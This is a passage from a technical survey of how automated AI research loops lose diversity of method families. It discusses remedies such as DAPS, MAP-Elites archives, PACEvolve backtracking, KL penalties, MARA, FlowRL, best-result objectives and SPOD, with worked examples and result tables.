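Raising the temperature only slightly increases how often a model chooses rare method families. He and colleagues argue that temperature spreads probability within families but leaves the families' shares unchanged, which is a little too strong, since a model that names the family in a single token will choose rare families more often at a higher temperature. If three families have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, the rarest rises to 0.02 at a temperature of 1.2. Splitting 25 percent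 of the probability evenly among the families raises it to 0.09 at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature also makes the code more random, which can cause the whole experiment to fail.

### Reweighting, memory and a gate

Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS) is a remedy that He and colleagues designed for their loops. It changes which edits the loop tests and when the loop backtracks, without changing the model's weights.

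1. The model proposes eight edits, each with a one-sentence description, and a keyword program assigns each edit to a method category.
2. The loop gives each edit a weight of 1/p, where p is its category's share of the last 20 accepted edits.
3. A memory holds the descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits as lists of numbers. The loop drops any new edit whose similarity to one of them exceeds 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical.
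4. The loop draws one of the remaining edits in proportion to the weights, runs it, and keeps it if the score improves enough.
5. Every ten iterations, a gate compares the gain on the loop's own score with the gain on separate audit data. If the difference is too large, the loop returns to the last version that passed and tells the model that a reversal took place, without revealing the audit scores.

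Suppose that 12 of the last 20 accepted edits changed the optimizer and one changed the data. Of eight new edits, seven change the optimizer and one changes the data. Each optimizer edit has a weight of 1.67 and the data edit has a weight of 20, so the loop picks the data edit 63 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent.

Reweighting can only promote an edit the model has written. If the model proposes data edits 1 percent of the time, a set of eight contains one only 8 percent of the time. Even with many candidates, reweighting narrows the gaps between categories but doesn't close them. If all categories have the same acceptance rate, their shares settle in proportion to the square roots of the rates at which the model proposes them, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

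He and colleagues tested the components separately. The table gives averages over their four tasks after 300 iterations. They measured transfer on the audit data.

| Components | Gain on the loop's own score, relative to the plain loop | Share of the gain that transferred | Loss of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 44% | 68% |
| Reweighting | 0.99 | 58% | 46% |
| Memory | 0.98 | 61% | 39% |
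| Gate | 0.95 | 67% | 55% |
| Reweighting and memory | 0.99 | 71% | 28% |
| All three | 0.98 | 79% | 21% |

The full method reduced the loss of clusters by 69.1 percent. Because the gate uses the audit data, He and colleagues also ran blind tests on data that no part of the loop had used. In these tests, the share of the gain that transferred rose from 41 to 74 percent. The relative improvement averaged 83.7 percent across the tasks. Reweighting and memory alone reached 67 percent without any outside data.

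The researchers expected memory to help only modestly, because it leaves the model's preferences unchanged, but it preserved more clusters than reweighting did. This may be because memory rejects edits with similar descriptions, and the cluster count also measures how similar the descriptions are. This overlap doesn't account for all of the improvement, though. When people assigned categories by hand on the instruction-following task, entropy over categories fell by 0.51 nats in the plain loop and 0.07 with DAPS, and the blind tests don't use descriptions.

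DAPS slows the loop only slightly in this setting, adding about four seconds to each five-minute experiment. On the instruction-following task, the loop took 163 iterations instead of 154 to reach 80 percent of the plain loop's final gain, and the difference was smaller on the other tasks. The results are sensitive to the similarity threshold. At 0.95 the memory rejected almost nothing and most of the benefit disappeared, while at 0.75 it rejected so many edits that the loop's own gain fell from 8.8 to 7.7 points.

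### Archives and separate populations

A loop that builds only on its best result can drop a promising kind of idea because another kind is temporarily ahead. MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), avoids this by keeping the best example of each kind. People first choose features, such as method family and code length, and divide them into ranges that form the cells of a grid. The search then picks a stored item, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell. The new item is stored if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the item already there.

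An optimizer idea that saves 3 percent of the training time therefore can't displace a loss-function idea that saves 1 percent. If the search picks its starting points evenly among occupied cells, both ideas get the same number of attempts. Empty cells provide no starting points, so the archive preserves the kinds of idea the search has already found but, unlike an outside list, doesn't lead it to new ones.

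The choice of features determines which variety survives. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs that rank documents, uses code length and edit distance from the other programs as its features. An archive like this could fill up with the same method written in different ways. *LEVI* (2026) tested how much features matter on a scheduling problem. With weaker features, 77 percent of the stored programs belonged to two of five families. With the full method, they were spread over four families, and the best program in one of these scored 50.4, compared with 49.3 for the narrower archive. Starting without LEVI's usual seed programs gave the widest spread, but many of the stored programs scored poorly.

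An archive can also grow without getting broader. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which applies the idea to recommendations, the number of entries kept rising after the first 100 evaluations while the average difference in meaning between them hardly changed. New entries had to differ from their nearest neighbours, but they mostly filled in the area the archive already covered.

Some systems also run several populations in parallel, known as islands, and occasionally copy good programs from one to another. Separation helps when chance decides which direction survives. Among equally good directions, one that starts with 5 percent of a single population has a 5 percent chance of taking it over. If it starts with the same share in each of ten separate populations, it has a 40 percent chance of taking over at least one. But each population then gets only a tenth of the tests, and frequent copying makes them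 behave like a single population.

If every island uses the same language model, the model's biases can also push them all toward similar programs. *CUCo* (2026) counters this by starting each island from a different program, written under different instructions. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent sees the best programs from neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them. The AgenticEvolve archive also records failed attempts, which the memory in DAPS leaves out.

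### Going back when progress stalls

An archive can store intermediate states as well as finished ideas. Go-Explore, developed for video games, saves promising situations, returns to one of them and explores from there. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) does something similar for quantum circuits, where the aim is to reduce the use of a resource-intensive operation called the T gate. One island always starts from the original problem, a second from partly solved versions and a third from nearly finished ones. The search favours programs with good scores but becomes less likely to pick a program as it accumulates offspring, much as AlphaZero's exploration term favours moves with few visits.

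Research agents don't necessarily return to earlier candidates on their own. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent extended the current best network in all its later proposals, even during long periods without progress. In its notes, the agent called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then it proposed another small variation.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, make the return automatic. Their program measures progress as the fraction of the remaining gap to the target that each improvement closes. Reducing an error from 10 to 9 counts the same as reducing it from 0.10 to 0.09 if the target is zero. A running average m combines these fractions:

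m = β × (previous m) + (1 − β) × (latest fraction)

If β is 0.9, for example, m falls to a tenth of its value after 22 iterations without improvement. When m drops below a threshold, the program returns to an earlier state, usually from early in the run, and deletes the later history from the prompt. With several islands, it can borrow from a more successful island instead.

PACEvolve also separates broad ideas from specific experiments. A language model merges similar ideas, summarises the experiments for each one, and removes the least promising ideas when there are too many. A permanent record of failures helps the model avoid repeating them.

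Yan and colleagues compared several systems on recovering the equation for an oscillator's motion from data. Each system had ten runs of 1,000 iterations. The figures are logarithms of the error, so −6 means an error ten times smaller than −5.

| System | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
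| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

When the components were added one at a time, managing the history improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs stayed stuck. Backtracking eliminated those failures but made the best runs slightly worse, because it left fewer iterations for refining good ideas. Adaptive sharing between islands then improved the average. These results compare scores, not the number of methods tried, so they are more direct evidence that backtracking helps runs escape dead ends than that it preserves variety.

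PACEvolve cut training time from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds on a version of nanoGPT that people had already heavily optimised. The changes involved data loading, the initial weights of skip connections, several settings and the schedule for training text length, so they came from more than one method family.

OpenEvolve already has an archive, islands and some random exploration, but these features don't guarantee the best result. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) breaks OpenEvolve's design down into these features and concludes that no way of organising the search is best for every problem.

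### Asking for unusual ideas

*Verbalized sampling*, a method from 2025, prompts a model for several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program then draws one according to those numbers. Other versions request answers that the model rates as unlikely. Writing several answers together can help because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. However, the probabilities are the model's own estimates and may not match how often it would give each answer.

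They may not add much either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for many answers. On a set of simple questions with many possible answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities with the plain prompt and 78 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92 and 89 percent.

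More variety can also mean lower quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with its own method, in which a small trained model writes a different creative cue for each request. Verbalized sampling gave more varied responses on all four models tested, but on both GPT models a judge rated its responses below ordinary ones (83.2 against 90.6 for GPT-5-nano). Combining the two methods gave the best results on every measure that counted both quality and variety.

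In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) give an agent written instructions for how far to depart from the obvious. The agent receives the title of a research grant and takes up to five actions to develop a proposal. It can search the literature, simulate a debate, or challenge an assumption, and each action has one of five creativity levels. A level-1 search looks for work close to the proposal, while a level-5 search looks in distant fields. They then use GRPO to train the agent on scores for novelty, feasibility and relevance.

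Language models compared each proposal with a reference proposal reconstructed from the real grant's later results. The table shows how often proposals from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model won.

| Version | Originality | Predicted citations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Worded levels, no training | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Levels as temperatures, with training | 19.8% | 11.5% |
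| Same actions without levels, with training | 46.6% | 24.9% |
| Worded levels, with training | 56.3% | 29.9% |

The levels hardly helped until the agent was trained to choose among actions, which produced most of the improvement. After training, worded levels worked much better than temperatures. The effective number of research idea types, out of seven, also rose from 5.2 for direct answers to 6.6. This is a rare case of reinforcement learning making proposals more varied, but Kargupta and colleagues measured variety across hundreds of different grant titles, so the result doesn't show that the agent would vary its ideas when returning to the same problem. Nobody carried out the proposed research, either.

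During training, the program sometimes swapped the agent's chosen action and level for another, doing so less often as training continued. Kargupta and colleagues say that removing these swaps reduced the effective number of idea types by about 0.7. But their results table lists the run without swaps under a version with a different reward, and the drop from that version is less than 0.1, so the benefit of the swaps is unclear.

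### What exploration costs

In the nanoGPT loop of Si and colleagues, one idea takes about 3.3 GPU-hours, so a 25 percent exploration share would use 107 GPU-hours in every round of 128 ideas, or almost 7,300 over 68 rounds.

Suppose a group has a smaller budget of 2,400 GPU-hours, about as much as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used in ten weeks. If each experiment takes 15 GPU-hours, the group can run 160. Reserving 25 percent of the budget for neglected directions provides 40 experiments, or four for each of ten directions. If one idea in ten works in a neglected direction, four experiments have only a 34 percent chance of finding one that works.

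Short pilot experiments can improve these odds. Suppose a pilot takes 2 GPU-hours and passes 80 percent of the ideas that work and 10 percent of those that don't. The group could run 13 pilots per direction and fully test the ideas that pass, about 22 across all directions. This would use about 590 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 40 full tests, and give a 66 percent chance of finding a working idea in a given direction.

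The calculation assumes that pilots make the same errors in every direction, but small experiments can be systematically wrong about some methods. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that two common training techniques, mixup and label smoothing, hurt a small network on an easy dataset but helped a larger one on a harder dataset. The differences were under one percentage point and came from individual runs, but a pilot on the smaller setup would have led to both techniques being rejected. Running full tests on a few randomly chosen ideas that failed their pilots would show how often this happens.

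Predictions can replace some experiments. Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites normally needs many evaluations. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) therefore fills its archive using a model that predicts scores, and the search helps choose which designs to add to that model's data. The predictions are likely to be least reliable where there are few past results, which is also where exploration matters most. An archive can still be useful with very few evaluations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates only 30 candidates per run, which typically fill 15 to 20 cells.

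Another way to save tests is to explore less over time. If the share starts at 25 percent and shrinks by a tenth every round, exploration will never use more than 2.5 rounds' worth of tests in total. A constant 25 percent share uses 17 rounds' worth over 68 rounds. But by round 68, the shrinking share would give each of ten directions only about one test in 50,000, so the search would not recover a direction it had lost by then. This is reasonable if early results settle which directions are good. But in research, a favoured method can run out of improvements, and a change of scale can make a rejected one useful. It is then better to raise the share again when progress stalls, as PACEvolve does with backtracking.

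Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a simpler rule, which they haven't tested. Every k-th experiment must try a mechanism the agent hasn't used before, whatever its estimated chance of success. The choice of k fixes in advance how many experiments are set aside for new mechanisms.

### When the results return to the policy

The main objection to all these methods is that a broad search doesn't produce a broad policy if training still rewards the average score. In the earlier example, direction A always yields an improvement of 1, while D occasionally yields 20, and five rounds of training on average results nearly eliminated D. If a quarter of the tests go evenly to the two directions, and training includes those tests, the results are:

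| | Probability of D in the policy | Share of tests for D | Expected best result in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.0 |
| After five rounds without exploration | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| After five rounds with exploration | 0.09 | 0.19 | 7.1 |
| The same policy with exploration turned off | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.1 |

Exploration preserves about half of the original best result, but only while exploration continues. The policy keeps some probability on D because it trains on the extra tests. If training gave those tests less weight to correct for them, the policy would narrow as much as it does without exploration.

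With GRPO, extra tests could even speed up the decline, because each test of a direction with below-average results lowers its probability further. Greedy acceptance adds a similar bias. He et al. argue that small adjustments reliably pass the loop's threshold, while structural changes have larger average effects but often worsen the score. A policy trained on accepted edits would therefore learn to prefer small adjustments.

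Having a program choose the direction, instead of the model, avoids part of the problem. If every training prompt names a direction, training can improve the ideas within each direction while the program decides how many tests each direction gets. But the model still has to follow the instruction, and the policy that Zou and colleagues trained became less responsive to its prompts.

Another option is to train on an archive that keeps one item per cell, however well other cells score. *DéjàQ* (2026) trains a language model on a MAP-Elites archive of practice questions. Doing the same with research ideas would give each kind of idea a place in the training data, even if its average score is low.

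## Changing what is distilled

A broad search can still produce a narrow policy if training rewards the average result. One way to avoid this is to use a training target that keeps the policy close to an earlier model, spreads probability over everything that works, favours the best result in a batch, or stops one family of methods from crowding out the rest.

### Staying close to a reference policy

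The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π/π_ref), with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The best possible policy under this objective gives a proposal y with reward R(y) the probability

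π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

For any two proposals, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this known result to work out when the optimum is diverse.

Suppose the reference gives two ideas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If they earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays at nine to one for any β. If their rewards differ slightly, the ratio depends strongly on β. The table shows the second idea's final probability.

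| β | Same reward | Second idea earns 0.01 more | Second idea earns 0.01 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.9996 | 0.000005 |

β is commonly set to 0.001, so the penalty often does little to prevent concentration. An even split in the middle column would need a β of about 0.0046, and the value would be different for another pair of ideas.

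Under the nanoGPT rewards, an excellent research idea whose code runs 90 percent of the time earns about 0.02 less on average than a harmless change that always runs. With a β of 0.001, the optimum would multiply the odds against the excellent idea by about a billion.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every option some probability, but in practice an option with a probability of 0.000005 will almost never be sampled.

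Repeated distillation acts like optimising with a penalty that gets weaker each round. Imitating successes for t rounds multiplies a direction's probability by s^t, where s is its success rate. Since s^t = exp(t log s), the result is the penalised optimum with log s as the reward and β = 1/t. If a system resets the reference to the latest policy after every round, the exponents add up, and after ten rounds a β of 0.1 has the effect of 0.01. The reference has to stay fixed to limit narrowing over the whole loop.

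Real training can concentrate a policy more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under ordinary penalised training, all but one run ended up writing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The formula can't explain why any run would settle on 2, so chance probably played a part.

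*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests another reason. With a small β, the ideal policy is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones unchanged. A network may be unable to represent that policy, but it can easily memorise one correct answer and repeat it. A small β puts so much weight on correctness that training moves towards this repetition. Removing the penalty altogether doesn't help either, because nothing then fixes the proportions among correct answers, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves.

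GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good proposals have the same probability at the optimum:

1. Choose a threshold for what counts as good.
2. Among the good proposals in a batch, find the one that the reference rates most probable. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good proposal y with R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). Leave the other rewards alone.

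In the example with equal rewards, the second idea gets a bonus of β × log 9. This multiplies its probability relative to the first by nine, so both end with a probability of 0.5. The effective number of valid strategies, as defined in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, rises from 1.4 to 2.

On the two-number task, many MARA runs wrote both numbers about equally often. The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. In open-ended chat, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the type of penalty, compared with 4.0 with GRPO. In one drug-design task, MARA found more good molecules than the standard algorithm, 6,834 against 6,569, but fewer structurally different groups, 59 against 67.

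That last result points to a limitation for research, because MARA evens out probability across individual texts rather than methods. A method family that the model can word in 60 ways still gets 30 times as much probability as one with two wordings. An outstanding idea also gets no more reward than an equally probable one that barely passes the threshold.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) aim to sample proposals in proportion to their reward instead of maximising the average reward. In the earlier example, direction A always yields 1, while D occasionally yields 20 but averages 0.4. Sampling in proportion to these averages gives A a probability of 0.71 and D 0.29, and further training doesn't change the split. The expected best result in 100 proposals is then about 9.3, compared with 1.4 after five rounds of training on the average.

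Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach to language models in *FlowRL*. They start from a target proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward. Here β multiplies the reward, so a larger value concentrates the policy more. Training minimises

(log Z + log π(y) − βr(y))²

where Z stands for the sum of exp(βr) over all possible answers. Nobody can compute that sum, so a small network learns an estimate of it. If the policy writes an answer more often than the target specifies, the expression in brackets is positive and training makes the answer less probable, even if it is correct.

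This target would make two equally good ideas equally probable. But Zhu and colleagues then multiply it by the reference policy's probability, which gives it the same form as GX-Chen and colleagues' optimum. They also divide log-probabilities by answer length, but two correct answers of equal length still keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy. In theory, then, FlowRL keeps an initially favoured idea from gaining a larger advantage, but doesn't remove the advantage it started with.

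Zhu and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and report an average improvement of 10.0 percent over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, along with more varied solutions. *GFlowRL* (2026) attributes the method's failures in large training runs to the learned estimate of Z and removes that estimate, which brings the size of the updates back to GRPO's level.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If two ideas both earn a reward of 1 but have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scaled rewards are about 1.1 and 10, so the rarer idea gains probability until the two are equally likely. The division also magnifies errors, because an idea with a probability of 0.001 that scores well by luck has its reward multiplied by a thousand.

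Sampling research ideas in strict proportion to reward works badly when useful and useless ideas earn similar rewards. If 1,000 harmless changes to nanoGPT each earned 0.307 and ten excellent ones each earned 0.318, the excellent ones would get only 1 percent of the tests. An exponential target with β = 500 would give them 71 percent, but it would also magnify the effect of small errors in the scores.

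### Rewarding the best result

Pass@k training, introduced for language models in 2025, rewards a group of k attempts if any of them succeeds. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a small increase in the success rate p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 8, this factor is 7.5 when p is 0.01 and less than a millionth when p is 0.9. Pass@k training therefore changes the policy mostly on problems the model rarely solves and very little on problems it has mastered, whereas ordinary training keeps narrowing the policy even on mastered problems.

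For graded scores, the equivalent is to reward the best score in the group. This doesn't necessarily keep a policy broad. For A and D, the share of D that maximises the expected best result depends on how many attempts the objective considers together:

| Attempts considered together | Best share for D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

With two or three attempts, the best policy mixes the safe and risky directions. With 100, it concentrates on the risky direction almost as completely as ordinary training concentrates on the safe one. This suits a setting where only the best result in a group is kept, but the policy is still narrow.

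Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use a smoother version of the best-result objective in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single problem while it is trying to solve it. The objective is the logarithm of the average of exp(βR), where R is the reward. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it with a factor in front that makes its limits easier to see:

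J = (1/β) × log(average of exp(βR))

When β is close to zero, J is close to the average reward, and as β grows, J approaches the maximum reward. D overtakes A when β is about 0.08. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this an entropic objective, but it doesn't reward policy entropy. On its own, it favours whichever option has the highest average of exp(βR).

A fixed β didn't work well across tasks. If β was too large early on, training became unstable, and if it was too small later, tiny improvements had little effect. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of 64 attempts, so that the effective number of attempts is 32. If one attempt beats 63 equal ones, it gets about 20 times the average weight, however small its lead.

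Exploration comes mainly from the choice of starting points. The program starts each group from a stored solution, which it picks with a rule based on AlphaZero's PUCT. The rule keeps PUCT's bonus for neglected options but scores each solution by the best result reached from it instead of the average. A penalty also keeps the model near its initial weights.

A run consists of 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and costs about 500 dollars. Using an open model with 120 billion parameters, TTT-Discover improved on the best known results for most of the problems it attempted:

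| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Program for an A100 graphics processor, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| AtCoder programming contest, score (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

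Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their method outperformed ThetaEvolve, a similar system, when both used the same model and amount of computation. They credit the method's objective and its choice of starting points, but the table can't show how much each contributed.

Training on one problem can also reduce performance. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied plain GRPO to programming tasks in which most attempts receive an informative score. In one run, performance peaked at 55.0 percent after a single step and then declined. These experiments used 320 attempts, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600, and had no store of earlier solutions, so the two results don't conflict.

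A best-result objective needs a standard that the policy can sometimes meet. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared several rewards on three tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding any improvement on the baseline led to an average score of 0.21, and rewarding only new records led to 0.29. The best reward led to an average of 1.03. It gave full credit for reaching a high threshold that moved with the search's own scores, apparently their 70th percentile. The rewards also differed in their penalties, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

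These objectives suit research problems where one strong result is enough and tests are easy to repeat, such as speeding up a program or finding a valid mathematical construction. They are riskier when scores are noisy, because the best-scoring of 100 equally good ideas will on average appear 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. Training on the maximum would then favour ideas with erratic results, so promising ideas need a second run before they enter the training data. A group that plans to use the same policy on many later problems has more reason to preserve a range of methods than to perfect one.

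### Correcting for favoured families

The remedy that Zou and colleagues designed, SPOD, works on method families directly. It changes the rewards in each group of ideas before GRPO uses them:

1. Tag every idea with its method family.
2. Use a fixed reference set of ideas to calculate the average score μ of each family. Then calculate φ, the number of standard deviations by which a family's average lies above or below the mean of all the family averages.
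3. Subtract β × s × φ from each idea's reward, where s is the standard deviation of rewards in the group and β sets the strength of the correction. Ideas from high-scoring families lose some reward and ideas from low-scoring families gain some.
4. Leave the best idea of each family in the group unchanged.

In an invented example, attention, optimizer and loss ideas average 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in the reference set, so φ is 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A group contains six ideas whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.099. With β = 1, the correction is 0.12 for attention and −0.12 for loss:

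| Idea | Reward | Corrected reward | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Attention 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Attention 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.83 |
| Optimizer 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.41 | −0.27 |
| Loss 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.61 | −0.55 |
| Loss 2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.62 | −0.26 |

With the correction, training reinforces only the best of the three attention ideas instead of all three. In a low-scoring family like the loss ideas, the exemption also keeps the best idea from getting the bonus that weaker ones receive, so Loss 2 overtakes Loss 1. Limiting the exemption to families with a positive φ would avoid this.

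Zou and colleagues prove that, without the exemption, the correction does not change comparisons within a family and multiplies the advantage from belonging to a high-scoring family by 1 − βs/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the family averages. They expect this factor to lie between 0 and 1. In the example it is −0.21, so the correction slightly overshoots. Overshooting is likely when β = 1 and a group draws evenly from all families, because s then includes differences between families as well as within them. Once a policy has concentrated on one family, s tends to be smaller and the correction milder.

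On the nanoGPT benchmark, averaged over five training runs:

| Measure | GRPO | Entropy term in the advantage | SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading family | 61% | 54% | 36% |
| Number of families among eight ideas | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Accepted families among the eight ideas | 59% | 68% | 82% |
| Top-ranked idea from an accepted family | 30% | 32% | 40% |

The improvements in variety and coverage over the next-best method are statistically clear, but the improvement in the top-ranked idea is not (p = 0.175) and rests on only 23 prompts. The standard for a match is also generous, because an idea only has to belong to the same family as the accepted change. In one case, the accepted change was to add weight decay, and SPOD's top idea counted as a match because it also concerned the optimizer, even though it proposed larger steps and batches and a shorter warm-up instead.

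Tests on the commercial recommendation system are more informative, because a coding agent carried out the ideas. The top-ranked idea worked 69 percent of the time with SPOD and 68 percent without it. At least one of the top three worked 83 percent of the time with SPOD and 79 percent without it. The larger gain for the top three is consistent with SPOD mainly adding alternatives. On the Rust compiler benchmark, the leading family's share was 20 percent with SPOD and 26 percent with GRPO.

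Adding the components one at a time, in a single training run for each version, gave these results:

| Version | Share of the leading family | Coverage of accepted families |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62% | 57% |
| With tags | 64% | 71% |
| With tags and correction | 39% | 76% |
| With tags, correction and exemption | 34% | 87% |

The correction accounts for most of the change in concentration. The separate effect of the tags is unclear because Zou and colleagues also say that all the methods they compared received tagged prompts.

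SPOD tolerates rough labels. When 40 percent of the labels were wrong, the leading family's share was still only 36 percent. At 80 percent, which is no better than random labeling with five families, the results were close to GRPO's. Dividing the ideas into two to eight families worked about equally well, but with 184 families the benefit disappeared. Randomly reassigning the corrections to families didn't help either, so the benefit depends on knowing which families usually score well.

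A larger problem is that SPOD treats differences between families as bias. Attention ideas may score higher because the verifier overrates them or because they are better, and the correction reduces their advantage in both cases. Keeping the best idea of each family limits the damage. The reference averages also stay fixed, so they can become outdated as a family runs out of good ideas. Researchers could recalculate them from recent experiments, but rarely tested families would then have unreliable averages.

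### Paying for difference

A simpler approach is to reward proposals for being unlike others. GX-Chen and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. DARLING rewards quality and diversity together, while outcome-based exploration gives a count-based bonus that is larger for answers that have rarely appeared. A typical bonus of this type is c/√n, where n is the number of times the answer has appeared and c is a constant, so the bonus for the hundredth appearance is a tenth of the bonus for the first.

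The danger is that useless proposals are often the easiest way to be different. How the reward combines quality and novelty makes a large difference, as three invented proposals show:

| Proposal | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and familiar | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fairly good and new | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Useless and very new | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

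If the reward adds novelty to quality, the useless proposal beats the good, familiar one. Multiplying them prevents this, and so does comparing novelty only among proposals of similar merit, as EVOL-RL does with answers on the same side of a vote. But multiplication works only if useless proposals have a quality near zero. In the nanoGPT loop, a change that achieves nothing still earns 0.307, so a policy could keep collecting novelty rewards for different harmless edits. Measuring quality as improvement over the original code prevents this.

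The reward that Kargupta and colleagues used to train their proposal-writing agent has a similar weakness. It averages a language model's scores for novelty, feasibility and relevance. The feasibility score is the lowest score of any phase of the research plan, so easy phases can't make up for an impossible one. But the final average still allows trade-offs between the three scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a proposal with 1.0 for novelty and relevance but 0.2 for feasibility gets 0.73, more than a proposal with 0.7 on all three. Without experiments, nothing corrects the language model if it mistakes unusual wording for a new idea.

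The measure of difference can also fail. A policy can avoid a penalty for shared words, like the one Si and colleagues tried, by rewording the same method, so a research reward needs to compare methods. The comparison also has to cover more than the previous round, because otherwise a policy could alternate between two methods and appear new every time.

### Recording why a proposal was tried

Before training its network, KataGo removes many of the visits that occurred only because of forced exploration. A research loop could apply the same principle by recording whether the policy chose each experiment's direction or the program assigned it, how probable that choice was, and how the experiment turned out. Training could then depend on how good a direction proved to be rather than how often the search tried it.

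For example, one direction might have 6 successes in 60 tests and another 2 in 5. A policy that imitates the successful proposals gives the first direction a probability of 0.75 because it had more tests. Shares proportional to the success rates, which are 10 and 40 percent, would be 0.20 for the first and 0.80 for the second. But two successes in five tests could easily be luck. Adding ten imaginary tests to each direction, one of them successful, gives more cautious estimates of 10 and 20 percent, and shares of 0.33 and 0.67.

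Training with GRPO on failures in assigned directions can work against exploration. But if the loop discards those failures and keeps the successes, every direction looks better than it is. It would be safer to count the failures when estimating how good a direction is, and leave them out when training the policy on the text of its proposals.

Even then, a research direction may get so few experiments that the estimates of its merit remain mostly guesswork for a long time.

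### Restarting, averaging or freezing the weights

Some remedies limit what distillation does to the model itself. Havrilla and colleagues restarted each round from the original model, which keeps narrowing from accumulating in the weights but doesn't stop the data from narrowing. Each round also has to teach the model everything again, and it can teach only what the saved data contain.

TTT-Discover takes restarting furthest by training from the initial weights for every problem. This keeps narrowing on one problem from affecting the next, but it also prevents the model from using what it learned on earlier problems.

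Another option is to average the trained model's weights with those of an earlier version, as Dang, Baek and colleagues did in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). When the two models differ only slightly, averaging their weights roughly averages their log-probabilities. For a policy at the penalised optimum, averaging equally with the reference is then equivalent to doubling β. Averaging therefore restores some of the model's earlier breadth but loses some of what it has learned, and the reference's own biases remain.

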